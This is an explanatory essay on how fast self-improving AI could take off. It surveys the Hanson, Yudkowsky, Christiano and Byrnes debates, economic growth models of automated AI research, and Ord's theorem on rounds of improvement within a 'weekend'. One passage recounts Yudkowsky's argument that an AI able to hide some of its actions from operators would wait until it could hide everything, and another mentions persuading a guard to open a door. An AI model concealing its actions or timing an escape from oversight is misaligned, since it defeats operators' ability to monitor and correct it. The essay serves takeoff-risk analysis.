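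Hanson agrees that humans left chimpanzees behind but attributes this to culture, an argument much like the objection about speech and writing that Yudkowsky took seriously. Free hands and wide ranges also gave humans more uses for what they passed on. In his view, chimpanzees have too little culture to gain more than minor benefits from it, while humans had enough for it to accumulate. This explanation doesn't require a great improvement in the architecture of the brain.

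Hanson agrees with Yudkowsky that useful genes don't cross from one species to another. But farming and industry spread from the few places where they began, and many latecomers did well. So for Hanson, the question about AI is how easily improvements leak from one project to another.

Yudkowsky gave reasons in 2008 to expect little leakage. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own internal concept of it, and neither can read the other's thoughts without a language built for the purpose. Even two copies of the same program would have this trouble if they had learned separately, and programs with different designs would have more. He thought trading improvements to their code would be harder still. AI developers in 2008 bought raw data from one another at most, and each program did its own learning.

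This is still roughly true of what a model has learned, since a company can't copy a single skill from a rival's model into its own. But it can read the rival's papers, hire its staff or guess at its method, then train a new model. Yudkowsky allowed for some trade in major insights, and those turn out to matter a great deal. Copying this way takes weeks or months, however, which is a problem for Hanson's argument. Leaks can slow a leader down if its takeoff lasts a year, but they would come too late if the takeoff happened over a weekend.

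### Christiano's slightly worse system

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, which looks less likely now than it did in 2008. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has taken over from Hanson in arguing for gradualism. Christiano's version of the argument doesn't depend on any view about brains or modules.

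Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and he expects the earlier AI to transform the world already. Even in this "slow" takeoff, he expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economy now takes about fifteen years to double, and doubling in four means growth of 19 per cent a year.

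In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano applied this to very short explosions. If some system could explode in a day, he said, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, "so that would have been the one to foom". The same goes for money. If a project can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody would have had reason to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that merely transformed the world, and make huge profits for six months. By the time a weekend explosion is possible, the team's rivals have AI researchers nearly as good as its own, and the industry it competes with has invested trillions.

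Christiano did allow for jumps in fields where few people had been working. On his account, AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go when DeepMind, a large laboratory, entered a field that individual programmers had led. He also thought a very fast takeoff was likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research for a long time, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly became willing.

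Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly less capable system would come first, but he thought it would achieve much less. He noted that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions, and that chimpanzees, though similar to humans, haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. An hour before Fermi's pile sustained a chain reaction, it almost could, but it was of little use to anyone. Similarly, he argued that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would wait, because it would still expect its operators to catch it, while one able to hide everything would act.

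He also doubted that weaker AI would transform the economy, even if it was very clever. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it takes years. A laboratory could therefore have a very powerful prototype while the rest of the world looked much as before. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved the car until a few years after the world ended.

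Bitcoin is weak evidence against Christiano, because he expects jumps in fields where few people are working, and few were working on digital currencies. The nuclear pile is harder for him to dismiss, since a chain reaction has a threshold however much money goes into it. He answered that AI should overtake human researchers at about the point where it works as fast as they do. Suppose AI systems take a year to become twice as good when humans do the research. AI would take over the research when it could also make them twice as good in about a year. It would be strange if nothing happened until AI could do it in ten seconds.

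Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed support from past events without making predictions, though the two did sketch some. Christiano loosely guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, might start at under $10 million a year in value and double annually. Yudkowsky thought he could be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that". At Christiano's rate, the value would still be under $320 million a year after five years. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits coding and agent work, in which an AI carries out long tasks on its own, with taking Anthropic above $65 billion in annualised revenue. The products aren't the same, but if Codex stands for AI coding tools in general, the guess was far too low.

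Christiano's broader forecast held up better. He expected useful AI to spread gradually through many industries and investment to reach trillions of dollars before any intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky called the trillions "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. By November 2026, Anthropic had compute commitments of $895 billion and OpenAI had $750 billion, according to *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two leading companies (Parekh, 2026). These commitments are for future spending, and neither company's revenue is near a trillion dollars. Still, AI had become one of the largest investments in the world before anyone had a superintelligence, which is much closer to the world Christiano described than to one in which an obscure prototype comes first.

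### Byrnes's brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that all of this could be true of today's AI but irrelevant to the kind that reaches superintelligence. He doesn't expect large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, to ever reach it. He expects somebody to find a different learning algorithm that gets there with very little hardware. He defends this "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, which many of his colleagues find laughable.

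Byrnes infers from the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, that a reasonably simple algorithm can learn almost anything, and that nobody has found it yet. The cortex consists of around a hundred million similar units, which he takes to be running more or less one learning algorithm. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. This design evolved on the African savannah, and humans later used it, unmodified, to learn farming, science and rocketry.

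He guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough both to train a human-level AI and to run it at human speed. He expects the new approach to need between zero and thirty person-years of work to get from its first impressive result to superintelligence, where the forecast *AI 2027* estimated millions. In calendar time, he expects this to take between zero and two years, with zero possible because a single training run of a couple of weeks might go all the way to superintelligence. Recursive self-improvement could shorten this further, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

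If Byrnes is right, Hanson's thousands of modules are no obstacle, because the algorithm learns them for itself. Byrnes replies to Christiano that weaker versions of the new AI would exist, but nobody would deploy them because language models would already do everything they could do, and do it better. That would help keep the approach obscure until late. The new AI would also have to be very good before it did anything language models can't, since, as Parekh notes, they now help to prove mathematical theorems and find software flaws faster than people can.

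Critics replied that the first working version would be inefficient. Suppose the finished algorithm needs one graphics card and the first version needs a thousand. A company with a large data centre can run that version immediately, while the team in the basement has to wait until someone makes it a thousand times more efficient. Meanwhile, the company can use its new AI to improve the algorithm's efficiency. One critic expected a much larger cluster to produce a system that could automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another pointed out that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared, and partial versions should be useful too.

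Byrnes answers that partial versions may be useful to an animal yet unimpressive next to a language model. He also challenges his critics to name the ingredient that would improve slowly enough to hold the new AI back for years after it first shows promise. They suggest computing efficiency, which they think would take a long time to go from a thousand times worse than the brain's to equal to it. Byrnes thinks most of that work would be finished while the approach still looked irrelevant.

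Nobody can settle this by measurement, because it depends on the hardware needs of an algorithm that nobody has. But Byrnes's scenario gives less support to the idea of a single team winning than it seems to. He expects the discovery to come from researchers who experiment with small models and openly publish their results, which staff at the large companies can also read. Once people know the method, he thinks tens of thousands of groups could use it. For one team to win, the final stage of the research has to be so short or so secret that nobody with a data centre joins in.

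### The record since 2008

Both sides have been wrong about something. Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and he expected this to happen as programmers accumulated modules. Developers instead trained single models that could write essays, translate and program, all by much the same method. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events from 2015 to 2020 had departed from Hanson's expectations even further than he himself had predicted, which he counted as his own mistake.

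Hanson's claim about hardware has held up much better. He argued in 2011 that most successes in AI come when computing gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, and suggests future growth of about 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, the computing power behind the largest runs would grow 12- to 20-fold in two years relative to that of a team with a fixed computing budget.

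Better algorithms may not make up for a small team's lack of computing power. According to an earlier estimate, they made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced important innovations from that period one at a time in small training runs to measure how much each improved efficiency. They could account for less than a tenfold gain. In *Linkpost*, MIT FutureTech's summary of the work, the researchers attribute most of the decade's improvement to innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

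A team in a basement could therefore have had most of the decade's good ideas and seen little benefit from them. The Chinese company DeepSeek is sometimes cited as a counterexample, since it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But 2.8 million chip-hours is far beyond a small team's reach, and Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* adds that DeepSeek's most effective innovations work best at large scale. Byrnes replies in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that people read too much into the long run of improvements to language models. Where the pattern is real, he attributes it to those models' need for data and computing power, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share. So there is strong evidence against a small team outrunning the world by improving the present kind of AI, but little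 evidence about a kind nobody has built.

Small teams can match existing models more easily than they can take the lead. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If that continued, a team with a thousandth of a leading company's training compute could match the company's current model in 20 to 30 months, but by then the company would have a more capable one.

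Developers with more resources follow much more closely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In August, Cloutier and colleagues had already judged the earlier Kimi K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Among the leaders, Parekh gives the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, 174.

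Evidently, either improvements leak or several companies keep finding them independently, and both possibilities weaken the idea that one project will have a secret nobody else can match. This doesn't rule out the weekend scenario, which depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead, a comparison Bostrom also makes. A period of 93 days is long enough for more than thirty takeoffs of 60 hours each.

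### The models outsiders can't test

These comparisons also rely on publicly available models, and the companies have stronger ones. Parekh writes of insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI who fear what their own unreleased models can do. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and uses it privately until releasing it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The published gap is three months, but the followers released a model at that level seven months after the leader had one. The followers may also have finished their model well before releasing it, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one. Even two companies with equal public scores could be half a year apart in private.

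Secrecy weakens one step of Hanson's argument, his claim that a project had to choose between keeping its best tools to itself and earning the money to grow. The leading AI companies do both. They earn tens of billions of dollars a year selling one model to the public while their own researchers use the next. This makes them somewhat like UberTool, except that they also have paying customers. How far ahead this could carry a company depends on how much the next model speeds up its research.

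## Whether self-improvement speeds up or runs down

Better AI can do more research, but research also uses up the easiest discoveries. A project whose AI works on improving itself speeds up or stalls depending on which effect is stronger. Bostrom's fraction includes both effects, as optimization power and recalcitrance, but gives no way to measure either. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of innovation whose terms are at least partly measurable. Most recent work builds on his model, including *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026).

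### The growth model

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, a laboratory needs half as much computing to get the same result. Let L stand for the amount of research labour. The speed of progress is then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) captures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because many of them try the same things. The exponent β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. If β is zero, a team of a given size improves the software by the same percentage every month for ever. If it is 0.5, that percentage halves each time the software becomes four times as efficient.

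Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is above zero, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last unless the team keeps hiring.

Now let AI do the research. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute, K, can run more AI researchers as each one comes to need less computing, so their number is proportional to K × A. Putting K × A in place of L gives

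growth rate of A = δ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. If β is larger, each improvement lowers it, however many copies the laboratory runs. If they are equal, the software improves at a constant percentage rate.

Bostrom's examples are special cases of this equation. Constant recalcitrance means λ equals β. His more explosive case, in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before, requires λ to be 1 and β to be 0, which means the AI researchers never duplicate one another's work and ideas never get harder to find.

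Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. The fifth doubling then takes three months if λ is 0.75 and a year if λ is 0.25.

| Doubling of A | Time needed if λ = 0.75 | Time needed if λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 1 year |
| 9th | 6 weeks | 2 years |
| 13th | 3 weeks | 4 years |
| 17th | 11 days | 8 years |
| First twenty together | 3 years | 82 years |

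Even in the accelerating case, nearly three years pass before a doubling takes less than two weeks. The model does not specify how short the rounds of improvement could be. Ord addresses this problem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

Replacing L with K × A also assumes that another copy of an AI is worth as much as another researcher. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, a reader objected that new colleagues bring new ideas and training, while copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company hiring more engineers has to settle for weaker and weaker ones, whereas every copy of an imaginary researcher called Ava would be as good as the original and could retrain in a new subject. The reader accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of her blind spots. If so,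 λ might be lower for AI researchers than for human researchers, on whom the available estimates are based.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The condition that λ exceeds β means that the ratio λ/β, the returns to research, is above 1. Papers often write this ratio as r, but they also use r for other quantities, so two values of r are comparable only if they share a definition.

When progress is steady, the returns equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubled twelve times while research effort doubled ten times, the returns were 1.2.

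Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this test in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI had taken over all the research, and asked whether its labour would grow fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. To estimate the returns, they compared how fast software in several fields had become more efficient with how fast research effort had grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their range as 1 to 4, almost all of which implies acceleration.

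Other estimates are more consistent with self-improvement running down. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated about 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision, with a range of 0.7 to 2.1 for vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill warn that the measures of research effort and of its results are both very imperfect. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train recent models, and their headcounts include staff who aren't researchers.

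Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and Winter's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

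Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Either outcome would be dramatic, but both forecasts describe what Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff.

The returns could also change over time. They might be 2 when AI takes over the research and fall below 1 a few doublings later, which would end the acceleration.

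### Researchers without enough computers

Research also needs experiments, which use compute, and nobody can build a data centre over a weekend. A million AI researchers with only enough computers for a thousand might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research. They combine the two into a single quantity, research effort, using a number σ (sigma) for how easily one can replace the other. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of each and gives them equal weight. Multiplying only its labour by a million would not quite double its research effort if σ is 0.5, but would raise it about 250,000-fold if σ is 2.

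If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation includes estimates of the number of staff, the average wage, the cost of renting chips and the amount of compute used for research. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, so if companies can easily substitute one for the other, they should have bought far more compute per employee.

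In the first of two models, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 2.58. By this estimate, the two are good substitutes, and a shortage of compute wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

The other model uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute. A technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ in this model is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would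 mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The weakest part of the data is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the model that counts experiments, since it assumes that the number of possible experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of that model's equation, which probably pushes the estimate of σ towards zero whatever its true value. The ratio itself is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was used for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

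So the choice between the models has to depend on how AI research works, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on that mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If they can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like that raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. An AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments would keep raising the ceiling, but nobody has measured whether AI can do that.

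### What a point of capability is worth

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led from the evaluation nonprofit METR, set out to measure the feedback while people are still doing much of the work. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up without any more human researchers or compute. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for ability that becomes infinite in a finite time.)

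They treat self-improvement as a loop with three links. More efficient software makes an AI more capable, a more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort makes the software more efficient. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another. To get the strength of the whole loop, they multiply the three:

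(returns to research) × (gain in research effort from capability) × (gain in capability from software efficiency) > 1

The product is much like k in Fermi's pile, in that progress accelerates if it is above 1 and slows if it is below. Because the terms are multiplied together, one very small term is enough to stop the loop.

They use 1 for the returns to research, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. With returns of 1, the next doubling requires twice as much research effort, so those 4.5 points have to make research about twice as productive to keep progress from slowing. That is roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7,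 so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

The observed gain in productivity is about 9 per cent for each point the score rises. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have compounded to more than ninefold.

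Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Research also depends on compute, so even a true fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research effort less than fourfold. Both corrections would bring the figure below 9 per cent.

The threshold is also uncertain. If the returns to research are 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, each point needs to add only about 8 per cent, so the average of 9 per cent would be enough. Recent points may also have added more than the average. If the first eight of those 16 points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop wasn't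 sustaining itself over the period they measured, but they don't rule out that it soon will. Chan and colleagues also think the newest systems are "likely approaching that threshold".

Self-improvement could also run down because many of the best algorithms help most in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which the available compute caps how much algorithms can help. In that case, an AI confined to one data centre would improve its software up to the cap and then stop gaining ability, whatever it discovered later. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. An AI with a fixed supply of compute would have good reason to look for algorithms that help in smaller runs.

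### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The loop requires an AI that is good at improving AI software, but that AI need not be good at medicine, diplomacy, or persuading a guard to open a door. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones kept improving at their old pace.

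They consider this the more likely outcome in the near term. An AI can change a training program, see at once whether it runs faster, and try again. It can't test a drug or a political strategy that way. By Sunday night the weekend team might have a system that was extremely good at code and mathematics but mediocre at much else. But the system might also discover a far better way of learning and use it to catch up in other areas.

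Acceleration could also be brief, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a million times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Some improvements also have natural limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

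METR saw something like a small-scale spurt when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. People started more slowly but kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. This is one task, and the published curve for the agents comes from a single run, but an intelligence explosion would run down if self-improvement followed the same pattern.

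A better test score isn't evidence that a system has become better at improving itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents. Many of these agents get steadily better at their tasks through an update procedure that never changes. For the improvement to be recursive, the procedure has to get better too.

### Better researchers and more of them

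The growth model treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this, taken literally, means enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's estimate, published in October 2026, separates the two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of compute.

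An intelligence explosion requires both AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do to increase fast enough. If AI becomes enormously efficient but people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, the speed of those people eventually limits the project. If AI can do nearly every task but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed supply of compute has to be spread over more and more work.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. This is essentially the ratio λ/β again, measured mainly by how much less compute it takes to run a model at a given level. The estimate for capability relies on METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that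 each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend that comes from bigger training runs and estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from across these uncertainties. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, capability grew fast enough but efficiency didn't. The result depends heavily on how quickly efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations using the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those using the fastest fifth.

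Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion. As a probability, it would probably be too high, because the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. If Whitfill and Wu's less favourable model is right, a shortage of experiments would stop many of the explosions Tadepalli counts.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect self-improving AI to grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude beyond people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past data and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026, but the United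 Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad thinks the usual arguments rely on too little evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent machines. He compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer.

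His most important argument is that good ideas get harder to find, for an AI as well as for everybody else. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one.

That seems right, but the growth model already includes the pond, as β. The outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ, and one of Thorstad's own examples suggests that it needn't be. Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to sustain it grew eighteen-fold. Effort doubled just over four times while transistors doubled more than 21 times, so the returns to research were about 5. This shows that ideas can get much harder to find while the returns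 stay far above 1. It doesn't show how fast an AI could improve, because chips don't do research and factories take years to build.

Thorstad also uses Moore's law against Bostrom. Bostrom had supposed that computers doubled in ability every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, and inferred that they became easier to improve as they got better. Thorstad is right that the effort grew. But the number of transistors added each year grew about three-million-fold, far more than the effort did, so recalcitrance as Bostrom defines it still fell. Thorstad's objection works only if intelligence grew much more slowly than the number of transistors.

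Thorstad argues that computers' intelligence has grown far more slowly than their hardware. Chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale, however. On the Elo scale for chess players, each extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo points means exponential growth in the odds. Cunningham and colleagues likewise assume in their calculation that each doubling of efficiency adds a fixed number of points. Progress can still accelerate if each point makes research more productive by a large enough percentage.

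Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Getting past that limit requires automating most of the remaining tenth, and then most of what remains after that. Tadepalli's estimate for capability suggests that AI has been doing this quickly enough, but it comes from 96 tasks with timed human attempts, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for research projects that take people years. Thorstad adds that physical limits will eventually slow any route to better AI, which Bostrom also accepts.

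In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply with evidence on the returns to research and by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They think the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar position. According to its abstract, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly bring rapid changes in AI capabilities that matter for safety. Thorstad's view allows for this, since he accepts that diminishing returns may not prevent progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

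A few rapid doublings before the easy ideas ran out could be enough to make a system its developers can't understand. For the weekend scenario to happen, the team's system would also have to outgrow the rest of the world.

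## How much self-improvement fits into a weekend

Most mathematical models of self-improvement treat it as continuous, as if every gain went straight back into research. In practice, improvement comes in rounds. A human or an AI has to design, build and test a better system before it can help with the next round. In an August 2026 paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and works out what happens if it can't shrink to zero.

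Jones's growth model provides only doubling times, not generation times, which measure how long each round of improvement takes. A process that doubles every second and one that quadruples every two seconds have the same doubling time, but the first goes through twice as many rounds. In the model's accelerating case, the seventeenth doubling took only 11 days. If each round is a three-month training run, a laboratory can keep up that pace only by making every new AI model about 300 times as efficient as the last.

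### Infinitely many rounds, or four

Ord borrows an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs taking over the design of computer chips. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast and need only one year for the second. The third takes six months, and the times keep halving, so the AIs' speed becomes infinite after four years.

The weekend scenario allows 60 hours, from six on Friday evening to six on Monday morning. Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes 30 hours, the second 15, and each later round half as long as the one before. These times add up to 60 hours, so infinitely many rounds fit. If each round doubles the system's ability, its ability becomes infinite at six on Monday morning.

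No real machine could keep to this schedule. By the twentieth round, the system would have to finish a cycle of research, training and testing in a fifth of a second. The fiftieth round would have to finish in the time light takes to travel about six centimetres.

Now suppose that no round can take less than five hours. The first three rounds end at midnight on Saturday, 3 p.m. on Sunday and 10:30 p.m. on Sunday. The fourth ends at 3:30 a.m. on Monday, and a fifth would run past the deadline. Four doublings make the system 16 times as capable as it was on Friday. If a round takes three months, even one that starts on Friday won't finish by the deadline.

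Ord proves a theorem that covers all such schedules. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes, and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Ability becomes infinite within a finite time if and only if

Σ Tₙ converges and Σ ΔAₙ diverges to +∞

For ability to pass every finite level by a definite date, the times of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, while the gains must add up to more than any finite amount. If the times had no finite total, only finitely many rounds could end by any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, ability would still be finite. If the gains had a finite total, ability could never grow by more than that total, even after infinitely many rounds. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds end by a definite date, and their combined gains carry ability past every finite level.

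Any minimum round time, even a millisecond, violates the first condition, because infinitely many rounds would then take forever. The total time also grows without limit if rounds shrink towards zero too slowly, for example if they take an hour, half an hour, a third of an hour, a quarter of an hour and so on.

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. In Bostrom's more explosive case, intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own square, and the continuous equation reaches infinity in a finite time. If each of the weekend's four rounds instead adds the square of the system's current ability, an ability of 1 grows to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. Each round multiplies ability by more than the last one did.

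Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. At first, growth speeds up as AI takes over the research and the rounds get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth might settle into a very fast exponential, and it would level off as the system neared some limit. (In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably wouldn't ignite an intelligence explosion.)

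### How much one round can add

The theorem is about infinite growth, but self-improvement could do harm within a weekend long before ability becomes infinite. Ord compares two feedback loops that show how different these two questions are. In one, round n takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies ability A by 2^A. In the other, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to ability.

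If the unit of time is a day and both loops start from 1 on Friday evening, they finish their fourth rounds at about eight on Sunday evening. By then, the first loop's ability has 620 digits and the second's is 3.1. Only the second loop's ability becomes infinite, which takes about a hundred days.

The same point holds with smaller numbers. Four rounds that each multiply ability by ten make a system 10,000 times as capable. If one redesign could take an AI from human level to far beyond it, the weekend scenario would need only one round. So the theorem alone doesn't refute the scenario. A refutation also has to show that a round short enough to fit into a weekend can't increase ability very much.

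A long round of self-improvement can also end during a weekend. If a team starts a training run in September and switches on the new model one Friday in December, the team gets three months' worth of improvement at once. Ord worries that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by AIs of intermediate ability.

A measure of ability can also reach infinity harmlessly. Suppose ability means how long a system works, on average, before it makes a mistake on a certain kind of task. If it stops making mistakes, that measure becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks and might still be hopeless at others.

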